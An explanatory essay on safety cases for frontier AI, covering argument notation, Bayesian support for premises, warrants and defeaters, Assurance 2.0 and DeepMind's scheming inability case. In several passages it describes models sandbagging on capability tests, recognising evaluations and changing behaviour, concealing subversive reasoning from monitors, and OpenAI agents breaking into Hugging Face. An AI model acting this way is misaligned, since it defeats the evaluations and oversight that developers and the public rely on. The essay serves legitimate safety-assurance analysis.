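# Stated Premises in AI Developers' Safety Cases: What They Support, Whatever the Author's Motive

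## What a safety case is and what question its premises raise

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Companies in nuclear power, aviation and self-driving cars write them, usually before a decision to build, license or deploy something. In the past few years, developers of the most capable AI systems ("frontier AI") have begun writing them too. The company that writes a safety case usually gains if readers accept it, so readers have to decide how much weight to give the reasons it states.

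*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces safety cases to industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport, where assurance once meant complying with specific design rules. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that such rules did not push developers to assess the safety of their systems comprehensively. A safety case makes the developer responsible for that assessment. Its reader assumes the system is unsafe until given a convincing argument that it is safe. The definition in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) includes the word "defensible", which similarly implies that the author must expect challenges.

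### The parts, and two ways of drawing them

A safety case's top claim is the conclusion that the rest of the case supports. It has to concern an outcome. Buhl and colleagues do not accept a top claim that describes a process, such as "We tested the system with the best available techniques." Their example of a top claim is that an AI system poses no unacceptable risk, where "unacceptable" means a probability of one in ten million or more per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths.

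The top claim rests on sub-claims, which together should imply it, and on an argument that explains why they do. The lowest level is evidence, such as test results, reports from outside red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weak points), and records of expert consultation. Assumptions are the conditions under which all this holds. The illustration by Buhl and colleagues includes a margin for a year of improvements in prompting and in the software around the model, and another for additional training. Once improvements and training use up those margins, the developer has to write a new case.

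A safety case also needs a scope. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, explains that safety engineers set one by drawing a boundary around the parts of the world that the designer controls. They argue for safety only under specified environmental conditions and, usually, only for intended use. A chatbot open to anyone with a free account fits this approach badly, because users can give it almost any task and some will intend harm. Buhl and colleagues accept such open-ended deployment as a legitimate scope, which makes the top claim much broader than the corresponding claim about something like a railway signal.

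Engineers commonly draw safety cases in either Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s, or Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), which comes from the London consultancy Adelard. The table shows an invented case for a model, M, in both notations. The case follows the "inability" pattern that Buhl and colleagues sketch, in which a developer argues that a system is too weak to cause serious harm even if it tried.

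| Line | Text | In GSN | In CAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | M poses no unacceptable risk of mass-casualty harm when the public uses it through the company's website. | Goal (rectangle) | Claim (ellipse) |
| 2 | M could pose such a risk only by guiding a novice through the making of a biological weapon. | Strategy (parallelogram) | Argument (rounded box) |
| 3 | M cannot guide a novice through the making of a biological weapon. | Sub-goal (rectangle) | Sub-claim (ellipse) |
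| 4 | M failed the company's tests on the hardest steps of that work. | Solution (circle) | Evidence (rectangle) |
| 5 | The tests drew out everything M can do. | Assumption (ellipse marked "A") | A further claim, left without support |

The two diagrams would look much alike, except that GSN arrows run down from each goal to whatever supports it, while CAE arrows run up from the evidence to the claim. The more important difference is in line 2. A GSN strategy describes how the author breaks a goal into smaller ones ("argue from inability"), and the reason the smaller goals are enough goes in a separate justification box, which the author may leave out. In CAE, that reason goes in the argument box. This example depends almost entirely on that reason, because a reader who can think of a second route to mass casualties, such as an attack on a power grid, has no need to look at the tests. Neither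 notation makes a weak argument stronger, but a diagram makes it easier to see which line the conclusion most depends on.

### Premises, inference and probability

A premise is a claim that someone offers as a reason for another claim, and an inference is the step from the premise to the claim it supports. Lines 2 to 5 are all stated premises because they appear in the document as reasons for line 1.

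An argument is valid if its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false. Lines 2 and 3 form a valid argument for line 1, because if M could pose the risk only by doing one thing, and M cannot do that thing, then M does not pose the risk. A valid argument can still have false premises. If its premises are all true, the argument is sound, and its conclusion must also be true.

The step from line 4 to line 3, by contrast, is inductive, which means that its premises, if true, make the conclusion more probable without guaranteeing it. How much more probable can vary. M might fail every test and still be able to do the work, because the testers wrote poor prompts or because M recognised the tests and underperformed on purpose (researchers call this sandbagging). Line 5 is meant to close this gap, but even with it, someone could ask whether the test tasks resemble the real ones.

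Most safety cases mix the two. Buhl and colleagues ask for a hierarchy of claims that "collectively imply" that the developer has met its objectives, which comes close to requiring the upper part of the diagram to be valid. They also ask the developer to explain how confident it is in each claim, since the evidence at the bottom rarely proves anything outright. An author can always make an argument valid by adding a premise, such as line 2 here. The premise is then open to doubt instead of the inference, but it is at least stated where a reader can find it.

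Bayes' rule puts a number on inductive support. In its odds form it reads:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose a model without the dangerous ability would fail the company's tests 90% of the time, and a model with the ability would fail them 18% of the time because of poor prompting or sandbagging. The likelihood ratio is then 0.90 / 0.18 = 5. A reader who gave line 3 even odds before the tests should move to five to one once M has failed, which is a probability of 5/6, or about 0.83.

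That gain is real but may still be far too small for a safety case, because it leaves a one in six chance that M has the ability. With that much doubt, line 3 alone cannot support a top claim of one in ten million per year. The developer would need more evidence for line 3, or other premises showing that harm stays extremely rare even if line 3 is false.

### Which developer documents contain such arguments

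AI companies publish several kinds of document about safety, and only some of them argue for a conclusion. The broadest is the safety framework, a company's standing policy on how it will measure and reduce risk across all its frontier systems. A safety case applies to one system. It can use the framework, for instance by arguing that the system stays below every capability threshold the framework sets. Buhl and colleagues add that the developer also has to justify the framework by explaining why a system below those thresholds is safe.

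A system card reports what the developer found when testing a particular model. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says that, for the system cards of its GPT-6.2 models, the company evaluated whether agents get around explicit restrictions, mislead users about obstacles, take destructive actions, carry out unauthorised requests from other agents, or break the company's rules for model behaviour. Such results correspond to line 4 in the example. They can serve as premises, but the reader still needs an argument to get from them to "safe enough".

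OpenAI acknowledges that this step is hard. No developer can test a model in every situation it might meet, so the tests are proxies, and how well they generalise is an open research question. In one of its own studies, OpenAI found that models with high rates of "metagaming", or thinking about the test they are taking, respected warnings more often in production than in comparable test cases, the opposite of what one might expect. Models that scored better on the test still tended to behave better in production, so the results kept some value as evidence. The likelihood ratio was above one, but nobody could have worked out its size from the test score.

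A risk report lies between a system card and a safety case. It sets out the evidence for and against a level of risk and reaches a judgement, but doesn't have to argue that the level is acceptable. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) chose the name for *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* to make clear that they were describing the risk as they saw it, not arguing that Anthropic had reached some level of risk fixed in advance, as "safety case" might suggest. The report is still closer to a safety case than its name implies. Anthropic's policy at the time promised an "affirmative case" for future models above a certain capability threshold, explaining how the company had reduced the risks of misaligned behaviour to acceptable levels. Bowman and colleagues presented their report as roughly such a case, written for practice. It concludes that the risk is "very low, but not completely negligible",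 and gives reasons that a reader can test like the premises of a safety case.

### Where practice stood in late 2026

For some years, the people who promoted safety cases for AI also warned that nobody could write a good one. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, a post for the UK government's AI Security Institute, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues stated that full and correct safety cases for frontier systems were not yet possible. The open problems they listed included how to specify the top claim, which notation suits AI, how to quantify confidence in an argument, and how far evaluations generalise. They proposed sketches and templates in the meantime.

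OpenAI took up the idea publicly on 28 September 2026, after its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model learns by trial and reward. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case. OpenAI called that standard "an aspirational north star" and doubted that it could soon make such cases as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity nobody has seen before.

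The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practice and the investigation of incidents. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reported that they apply only to reinforcement learning, not to internal or customer deployment. OpenAI recommended that developers avoid rewarding models for exploiting flaws in their training tasks and track whether models notice that they are being tested. It also recommended that developers attack their own sandboxes (the closed environments in which models run) with models from the current training run, store agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them, and set up live monitoring that can pause a run automatically. The commentator thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, also highlighted the organisational items: written dissents in the form of pre-mortems, and sign-off by the research lead, the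 head of safety and the chief scientist.

Most of these items are practices. By the standard of Buhl and colleagues, a list of practices can support a safety case, but the case also needs an argument that the remaining risk is low enough given those practices. OpenAI offered the items as parts of future safety cases, not as a complete one. thezvi called it a good aspirational list but did not think that carrying out all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

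Seven weeks later the company's language had changed, and OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post of 18 November, that it had "introduced new processes such as safety cases" and now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before external release. At each stage OpenAI asks whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. That question has the form of a safety case's top claim. However, a process that produces safety cases can produce good or bad arguments, and the announcement alone gives readers no premises to examine.

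Outside assessors gave a better view of some premises. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. It described their work as "complementing our safety cases", in a passage that thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo's team is to assess four claims: that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong evaluations do not elicit subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. These would serve well as sub-claims in a safety case, and they depend on one another. If subversive reasoning would escape detection, a clean record in evaluations and internal use is much weaker evidence, since successful concealment would also produce a clean record.

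The latest contributions disagree about whether AI progress should depend on demonstrations of safety. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* covers a post in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The post followed an essay of 22 November by the company's chief scientist. On 30 November Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argued against making AI progress depend on such demonstrations. One of his two main objections is that blocking dangerous deployments does not address other dangers, such as the theft of a company's algorithms. The other is that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough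 to be dangerous is safe. He argues that auditors would therefore have to rely on unprincipled judgement while under heavy pressure to approve, and that companies would carry on as before with a stamp of approval. The second objection concerns what the available premises can support, so it would hold even if every company wrote in good faith. The pressure to approve is a separate worry about the people who write and judge the cases.

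### Truth, support and conduct

Disputes over safety cases often confuse three questions that have different answers and need different evidence. The questions are easy to distinguish in the case of model M.

The premises are true if M failed the tests and the tests revealed everything M can do. Someone with access to M could rerun the tests and find out.

Whether the premises support the conclusion is a question about the argument. Even if M failed the tests, they may have been so poor that a dangerous model would have failed them almost as often. Or line 3 may be true while line 2 is false, because M could do harm in some other way. An outsider with some knowledge of the field can often judge the argument from the document alone.

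Whether the company acted on the premises is a question about its conduct. Suppose internal messages show that managers fixed M's release date before anyone had run a test. Then the company did not rely on the reasons it offered. This does not make M any more capable, and the inference from lines 2 and 3 to line 1 is as valid as before. The messages are some evidence of what the company would have done had M passed the tests. They may also give a reader reason to doubt line 4, if the company ran the tests alone and nobody else can repeat them. That doubt is about whether a premise is true, and a second set of tests by someone else could settle it.

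## How much support a stated premise gives

Two safety cases with equally well-tested premises can support their conclusions to very different degrees, because support also depends on how the premises fit together. The invented case for model M depends on two claims together, that M could cause mass casualties only by guiding a novice through making a biological weapon and that M cannot give such guidance. If a reader rejects either claim, the other does not establish that M is safe. Premises can also support a conclusion separately. If the company had shown both that M lacks the knowledge for this work and that its filters stop every request for help with it, a reader could reject one finding and the other would still support the conclusion.

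Google DeepMind's published argument about scheming by its model Gemini 2.5 Pro combines the two arrangements. A model schemes when it covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes the argument as having two branches. The first is the claim that, to cause severe harm, a scheming model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and situational awareness (a working knowledge of its own circumstances). The second is the claim, based on tests, that Gemini lacks at least one of these abilities. If severe harm requires both, lacking either one would prevent it. The stealth tests and the awareness tests therefore support the conclusion separately, but both depend on the first claim.

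Suppose each inability claim has a 0.8 probability of being true and the two are independent. The chance that both are wrong is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the chance that Gemini lacks at least one ability is 0.96. If the claim that harm requires both abilities has a probability of 0.9, the whole argument holds with probability 0.9 × 0.96 = 0.864. More testing of the model could not raise that above 0.9.

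The reviewers looked for counter-examples to the shared claim and found two among ordinary software errors. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Neither incident required stealth, only privileged access to running systems and a lapse in ordinary controls. Knight Capital's loss falls short of the $1 billion that the reviewers took as one mark of severe harm, but they put the CrowdStrike losses at $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. Because both incidents were accidents, they don't show how often a scheming model would find such an opening, but one clear counter-example is enough to refute the claim that harm requires great stealth.

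### The step from evidence to claim

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin used the term "warrant" for the general rule that justifies a step from evidence to claim. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, note that writers on safety cases draw mainly on the study of informal argument, and on Toulmin in particular. In M's case, the warrant linking the failed tests to the claim of inability is that a model able to guide a novice would have passed them.

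Authors often leave the warrant out because it seems obvious. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, give it a box of its own, which they call a side-claim, and show that it is logically one more premise. Write W for the warrant, S for the supporting claim and C for the conclusion. Then

if W, then (if S, then C)

is equivalent to

if W and S, then C.

A warrant needs evidence as much as any other premise does. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate this with an example from the Second World War, when the US Army Air Force asked its statisticians where to add armour to its planes. Returning planes had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage, 1.55 in the fuel system and 1.11 in the engine. Because every plane in the sample had come back, the holes showed where a plane could take damage and survive. The statistician Abraham Wald therefore recommended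 putting armour where there were no holes. He accepted the data but rejected the warrant that the parts with the most holes most needed armour, which would have led to the opposite recommendation.

To expose this kind of mistake, Bloomfield and Rushby ask authors to split what might have been one claim into two. The first should be about "something measured", such as a score below a threshold on a named set of tasks. The second should be about "something useful", such as a model's inability to help a novice attack a power station. The warrant should connect the first claim to the second.

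Assumptions are premises that the author states without giving evidence. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) sketch how a developer could argue that a model is too weak to add unacceptable cyber risk. They assume that conventional and novel attacks together cover all attacks, which is true by definition, since "novel" here means "not conventional". They also assume that weak testing effort and deliberate underperformance cover every important way in which a test could understate a model's ability. This second assumption looks the same as the first in a diagram, but it could easily be false, and definitions can't settle it.

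### The removal test

A critic who finds a bad premise needs to know whether it is load-bearing, meaning that the rest of the case would not adequately support the conclusion without it. To test this, a reader first decides how much support the decision requires, then strikes out the premise and anything that rests only on it, and judges whether what remains gives enough support. Striking out a premise means no longer counting on it, which is different from supposing it false.

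Whether a premise is necessary depends on the standard the reader has set. A premise that raises the probability of a conclusion from 0.90 to 0.99 is necessary if the decision requires 0.95, but not if it requires only 0.80. Readers also have to test premises in groups. In DeepMind's argument, a reader can remove either the stealth tests or the awareness tests and still have the other, so at a modest standard neither set is necessary by itself, but removing both leaves the conclusion with no support.

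*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, August 2026) came close to running this test on a whole branch of an argument. In the paper, a fictional company called RobotCorp wants to use a coding agent built on Gemini 2.5 to write software for robots that work beside people. The team began with DeepMind's inability argument, found doubts about it that they could not resolve, and added controls: monitoring the agent's code, ways of taking affected systems down, and changes to the robots so that they tolerate harmful code. Many of the doubts would have been fatal to an inability argument on its own, but they mattered much less once the case relied mainly on the controls. The team concluded that there was a strong case for deleting the inability branch. The exercise showed that the conclusion rested on the controls,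 but nobody had yet gathered evidence that they would work.

### The cyber inability template

The template by Goemans and colleagues is detailed enough to show how this applies to a realistic argument. Its top claim is that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The developer divides the risk into novel attacks, which it promises to watch for after release, and conventional attacks, which it can test for in advance. For conventional attacks, it writes out "risk models", each with an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, the AI model would enable a technical non-expert to find or exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure at the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. Goemans and colleagues advise starting with the easiest risk models, since a system that fails at those is unlikely to succeed at harder ones.

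The developer then replaces the attack with proxy tasks, which it can safely measure. These are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver breaks into a practice system and finds a hidden string of characters. One set covers finding flaws and another covers exploiting them. To choose a pass mark, the developer needs to know how non-experts and apprentices do on the same tasks with only internet search. Finally, it has to show that its testers drew out everything the model can do, a process called elicitation. To account for the most sophisticated attackers, the testers must try many prompts, give the model tools and agent software, train it further on relevant examples, and continue until the model's results stop improving.

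Goemans and colleagues also identify defeaters, a common term in this literature for reasons to doubt an argument. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the conclusion is false, while an undercutting defeater is a reason to think the evidence does not support that conclusion. Most of the template's defeaters are undercutting. For example, testers under commercial pressure might choose tasks that the model does badly, or a hostile state might train the model on a private database of software flaws, which the testers could not do.

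For a single risk model, the argument reduces to three premises. The probabilities here are invented, because Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as either true or false once a developer has substantiated it.

| Premise | Probability | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Failure: the model fails the proxy tasks. | 0.95 | The testers made a scoring error. |
| Elicitation: the tests drew out the model's full ability. | 0.90 | The prompts were poor, or the model underperformed on purpose. |
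| Tracking: a model that could help with real attacks would pass these tasks. | 0.80 | Real attacks need skills that the tasks leave out. |

If all three premises are true, the model cannot give the non-expert the help described in the risk model. No two of them support that conclusion without the third. The tracking premise is the warrant, and in this example it is also the weakest of the three. The warrant is often the weakest premise because testers can measure a score far more easily than they can determine what it means.

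An argument of this form works only for systems that are actually weak. Barrett and colleagues expect it to stop working for the most capable systems, and cite the stealth and situational awareness of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. But any case that argues from test results to behaviour in the world depends on some version of the same three premises.

### What the three probabilities imply

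If the premises are independent, the probability that all three are true is

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.684.

If three independent premises have probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80, the chance that all three hold is only about 0.68, or a little better than two to one. The premises may not be independent, but a reader can still set limits on this chance. The chance that at least one premise fails is no more than the sum of their individual chances of failing, 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.35. The chance that all three hold is therefore at least 0.65, and it is at most 0.80, the probability of the weakest premise.

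Bloomfield and Rushby offer the product and the "sum of doubts" as two reasonable ways of combining probabilities, and expect good estimates to fall between them. But if premises tend to fail together, the joint probability is higher than the product and so falls outside that range. One premise can also become less likely as another becomes more likely. If testers picked tasks because the model does badly on them, the model is more likely to fail them, but the tasks are less likely to track real attacks. The joint probability then falls towards 0.65.

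The calculation also shows where extra work would help most. Raising the failure premise from 0.95 to 0.99, by checking the scores again, lifts the product only to 0.713. Raising the tracking premise from 0.80 to 0.95 lifts it to 0.812. A developer would therefore strengthen the argument more by studying real attacks than by adding test runs to support a premise that is already strong.

The figure of 0.684 is the probability that the premises are all true, which is lower than the probability that the conclusion is true. The model may be incapable of helping an attacker even if the argument for saying so breaks down. Suppose the conclusion has a 0.7 chance of being true when at least one premise fails. Its total probability is then

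0.684 × 1 + 0.316 × 0.7 ≈ 0.905.

The 0.7 is an average over different ways the argument can fail. If the failure premise is false, the model passed the tasks, which is evidence that it can help an attacker, and the conclusion might have only a 0.1 chance of being true. If the model did fail but the tasks were unrepresentative, the reader must rely on whatever else is known about the model, perhaps its small size or a poor record in related work, which might justify 0.8. Weighted by how often each case happens, the two figures average 0.69.

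A critic who shows that the tasks do not track real attacks therefore removes the argument's support but does not show that the model is dangerous. Reviewers can reject an argument and still accept its conclusion on other evidence, as happened with one of Anthropic's risk reports. But the developer cannot credit its safety case with the whole 0.905, because almost a quarter of that figure comes from what the reader already believed about the model. A reader who gave the conclusion only a 0.2 chance if a premise failed would arrive at 0.747 from the same document.

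Whether 0.905 is enough depends on what happens if the conclusion is false. Bloomfield and Rushby write the chance of a critical failure as a product:

chance of failure = chance that the system is faulty × chance that it fails if faulty.

Here the "fault" is a dangerous ability that the tests missed, and its probability is about 0.095. To meet the limit of one in ten million per year that Buhl and colleagues give as an example, the yearly chance of catastrophe from a model that did have the ability would have to stay near one in a million. The inability argument therefore supplies about one factor of ten, and other premises have to supply the other six factors of ten. Even one factor of ten is useful. Bloomfield and Rushby note that early nuclear regulators seemed to presume that protection systems were faulty, so they required enough random testing to show a failure rate below one in a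 thousand. If the regulators had accepted 0.9 confidence that a system had no fault, showing a failure rate below one in a hundred would have given the same overall figure with much less testing.

### When two findings are one finding

Developers often answer doubts about one test by reporting another. The value of the second report depends on how much it could have differed from the first. Suppose a reader starts from even odds that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and two findings each favor that conclusion with a likelihood ratio of 5. If the findings are independent given the truth, the ratios multiply and the odds become 25 to 1, which leaves a 1 in 26 chance that the model has the ability. If the second finding only repeats the first measurement, the odds stay at 5 to 1 and the chance is 1 in 6. A reader who treats the repeated finding as independent will therefore underestimate the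 chance that the model has the ability.

A formula that Bloomfield and Rushby derive from the rules of probability explains the difference. For a claim C and two pieces of evidence, E₁ and E₂,

P(C given E₁ and E₂) / P(C given E₁) = P(E₂ given C and E₁) / P(E₂ given E₁).

The right-hand side is large when E₂ is unlikely given E₁ alone but likely given both E₁ and C. In the earlier tests of M, a harmless model fails 90% of the time and a dangerous one 18% of the time. After one failure, the probability that M is harmless is 0.833. The probability that M also fails a second, independent test is 0.833 × 0.90 + 0.167 × 0.18 = 0.78. The ratio is 0.90 / 0.78, or about 1.15, which raises the probability that M is harmless from 0.833 to 0.96. If the second test only repeats the first, M is certain to fail again whether or not it is dangerous, so the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 0.833.

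This is why Bloomfield and Rushby tell authors to look for diverse evidence. Once software has passed many tests, another pass is expected and adds little support, but analyzing the code could still reveal something new.

Barrett and colleagues had the same problem with RobotCorp. They listed eighteen defeaters: four against the controls, eleven against the inability branch and three against the general structure. Some examples show how differently these affect the case.

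| Defeater | What it attacks | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| The stealth and awareness claims rest on the same proxy-evaluation method. | The independence of the two inability claims | High |
| A model with situational awareness could recognise a test and change its behaviour. | Both sets of test results | High for the inability branch |
| Tools, memory and other software could add stealth that the tested model lacked. | The step from the tests to real use | High |
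| Human baselines are noisy, and the comparison reverses on two of five tasks. | The stealth results | Moderate |
| The control argument works only if its four properties share no way of failing. | The claim that the controls are jointly sufficient | High |

The defeater in the top row does not imply that either inability claim is false. The two claims, each with a probability of 0.8, gave 0.96 together because the argument failed only if Gemini had both abilities. If a single flaw in the method would spoil both results, the combined figure drops back towards 0.8. The second row describes such a flaw, since a model that recognised the tests could hide both its stealth and its awareness. The same worry about dependence applies to the controls in the last row, so RobotCorp could not avoid it by dropping the inability branch.

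None of these defeaters had been resolved when the paper appeared. Barrett and colleagues caution that an unresolved defeater marks a place where the case needs more evidence or argument, and does not show that the case will fail.

### Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby developed Assurance 2.0, the method behind both reviews of the DeepMind argument, to give doubts like these a definite place in a safety case. Their standard is "indefeasible" justification, meaning that no credible doubt remains that could change the decision. A finished case may still contain doubts, but its authors must have examined them, judged the risk small enough, and recorded that judgement. According to the external reviewers, DeepMind fell short of this standard because it identified several defeaters itself but neither estimated their risks nor explained why it found them acceptable.

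An Assurance 2.0 argument uses only five kinds of step: breaking a claim into parts, making a vague claim more precise, replacing a claim about one thing with a claim about another, calculating a value, and bringing in evidence. Wherever possible, every step except bringing in evidence must be deductive, so that the lower claims and the side-claim together guarantee the claim above. For example, if a developer argues hazard by hazard, the side-claim must state that the list of hazards is complete and that the developer has considered the hazards in combination as well as individually.

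The argument for this strictness is that every merely suggestive step "harbors an anonymous doubt", and making the step deductive turns that doubt into a stated premise. Critics object that real arguments do not work like this. The philosopher Trudy Govier coined the label "natural language deductivism" as a criticism, and Bloomfield and Rushby adopted it "with pride". They concede that the premises are plausible rather than certain, and that some steps will be hard to make deductive. They want the gap in those steps marked with an assumption or an open defeater.

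Deductive steps also push most of the uncertainty down to the evidence at the bottom, where Assurance 2.0 relies on confirmation measures. These measure how far the evidence changed the probability of a claim, which can be very different from how probable the claim is afterwards. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss several, including one due to the economist John Maynard Keynes and one that the statistician I. J. Good developed from wartime codebreaking:

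Keynes: log [ P(C given E) / P(C) ]

Good: log [ P(E given C) / P(E given not-C) ]

Good's measure is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. If a reader already gives a claim a probability of 0.95, a weak test with a likelihood ratio of 1.1 raises it only to 0.954. A better test, with a ratio of 5, raises a second claim from 0.5 to 0.83. The first claim is more probable, but its test added very little support. In base-10 logarithms, Good's measure gives 0.04 for the weak test and 0.70 for the better one, while Keynes's gives 0.002 and 0.22. A developer's case that ends in "very probably safe" may also add little support, with the high probability coming almost entirely from what everyone believed at the start.

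Evidence that supports a claim also does not necessarily support what follows from that claim. In another of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, someone draws a card and learns that it is an ace. This supports the claim that it is the ace of hearts, raising the probability from 1 in 52 to 1 in 4. The ace of hearts is red, but learning that the card is an ace leaves the probability that it is red at 1 in 2. A safety case wrongly assumes that support carries over if it uses test results to support a claim such as "the model is harmless in tests and in use", and then concludes that the model is harmless in use. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore require evidence for each part of a compound claim.

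The external reviewers of DeepMind's evidence found moderate confirmation that Gemini does not reliably show top human-level stealth on the tasks DeepMind designed, but only weak confirmation that it lacks the stealth that would matter in deployment. They judged the awareness tests the same way.

Assurance 2.0 also requires authors to attack their own argument as they build it. They attach each doubt, called a defeater, to the exact claim or step it challenges and then investigate it. If the defeater proves wrong, they record why, so that later readers with the same doubt can find the answer. If it proves right, they must change the argument or the system. Reviewers can go further and write a full counter-case, partly to correct for bias.

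The standard may be out of reach for AI. Bloomfield and Rushby remark that a safety case can organise the reasons for trusting a system but cannot create them. When engineers write the case after building the system, they have to find those reasons in its design, and machine-learning systems may lack the structure to provide any. An AI developer would then have only evidence from the system's behaviour, where deduction helps least.

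### The dispute over putting numbers on confidence

The probabilities attached to the cyber template were invented to show how premises combine. Some researchers have proposed techniques for calculating how confident a reader should be in the top claim of a real safety case. Graydon and Holloway, at NASA, examined twelve of these techniques. Five used Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of variables with a probability attached to each link. Six used Dempster–Shafer theory or related methods, which distinguish disbelief from lack of evidence, and one used weighted averages.

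Graydon and Holloway first reproduced the original examples where they could, then altered them to see whether the results stayed sensible. For nine of the twelve techniques, they found a case where the technique gave an implausible answer. They couldn't construct fair counter-examples for the other three, because two had no worked example they could replicate and the example for the third was unsuitable. Some techniques hid gaps in the evidence or evidence against the claim, and some gave answers that depended on how broadly the analyst happened to define each hazard.

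Averaging confidence scores can hide evidence against a claim. Suppose a system has twenty-one hazards, and its developer has dealt fully with twenty, which each score 1, and ignored one, which scores 0. If each hazard counts equally, the average is about 0.95, even though a known hazard could still cause an accident. Multiplying the scores would give zero.

Only two of the techniques came with any empirical test. For the first, thirty-one master's students rated the strength of sample arguments on a five-point scale. The technique's answers typically differed from the students' by between 0.66 and 1.10 points, depending on the type of argument, and the students differed from their own earlier ratings by about as much. Graydon and Holloway called this encouraging but objected that the researchers had apparently used the same data to tune the technique and to test it. For the second, thirteen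 of twenty-one safety experts agreed that the technique would make assessments more accurate and the rest were neutral, but Graydon and Holloway doubted that the experts were in a position to know. They concluded that such techniques need much more validation before anyone relies on them to decide whether to put a critical system into service.

Bloomfield and Rushby accept much of this, and even overstate it by writing that all twelve techniques had produced implausible results. They blame these results on using the same techniques to judge both whether an argument is sound and how confident to be in it, and they consider probability a poor tool for judging soundness. In Assurance 2.0, a reader first checks the logic and calculates a probability only for arguments that pass. A case that ignored one hazard in twenty-one would fail the first check, because its side-claim that the developer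 has dealt with every hazard would be false. They add that their ways of combining probabilities are conservative, and that allowing only five kinds of step removes many of the difficulties that Graydon and Holloway found.

This answers the objection in principle, but Bloomfield and Rushby had not yet tested it. They planned to try Graydon and Holloway's examples once their software was fully developed. They also admit that their calculation has a serious problem, because confidence shrinks as an argument grows. If a step has three subclaims and a side-claim, each at 0.99, the claim above them gets 0.96. With further layers of such steps, the figure falls to 0.85, then to about a half, and at the fourth level to less than a tenth. Aircraft with very large safety cases are far more reliable than that. Part of their explanation is that a longer argument can use smaller steps, each with better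 evidence, so its inputs should be higher than those of a short one. They also accept that different people will supply very different inputs. They advise using the numbers to compare parts of a case and decide where to focus effort, and leaving the final decision to human judgement.

AI researchers have mostly been cautious too. Goemans and colleagues chose a top claim without a number because linking test scores to a numerical limit would suggest a rigour that does not yet exist. They thought attaching probabilities to individual claims might still improve a case, but left this to later work. RobotCorp's case set a numerical target of one in 10,000, but its own list of defeaters includes the objection that nobody had derived the figure.

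The external reviewers of DeepMind's case used confirmation measures to weigh its evidence, but in their main findings they reported verbal grades such as "moderate" and "weak" instead of numbers. They left the numbers out because the inputs were too subjective, the test results overlapped, and the main disagreements were about whether the tests measured the right thing. The two team members who did the weighing found that it made them examine the evidence from several sides, but that the results were "not directly useful".

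## Why an author's motive does not refute a premise

The calculations for the cyber template had no term for what the developer would gain if readers accepted its case. The argument for leaving it out has three steps:

1. How far a premise supports a conclusion depends on what the two assert and on the facts that connect them.
2. An author's motive for stating a premise is neither part of what it asserts nor one of those facts.
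3. So the same premises give the same conclusion the same support, whatever the author's motive.

Step 1 only spells out the definition of support. In a valid argument, support depends only on what the premises assert, while in an inductive one it also depends on facts that connect the premises to the conclusion, such as how often a dangerous model would fail a given test. Step 2 is easier to attack because it is false when the premise is about the author. For example, if a company asks readers to trust its tests because it gains nothing from releasing model M, its sales forecasts are evidence against that premise. Motives can also shape the tests themselves, which raises an objection that is harder to answer.

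### One text, three authors

The same safety case for M, word for word, could come from the company that built M, from a rival that wants M off the market, or, by chance, from a program that prints characters at random.

In every version, the premises about M's one dangerous use and its inability still imply that M does not pose the risk. The inference from test results to inability is weaker, but it is also the same in every version. With the invented failure rates used earlier (90% for a harmless model, 18% for a dangerous one), a reader who began at even odds and knows that M failed should be about 83% confident that M lacks the ability.

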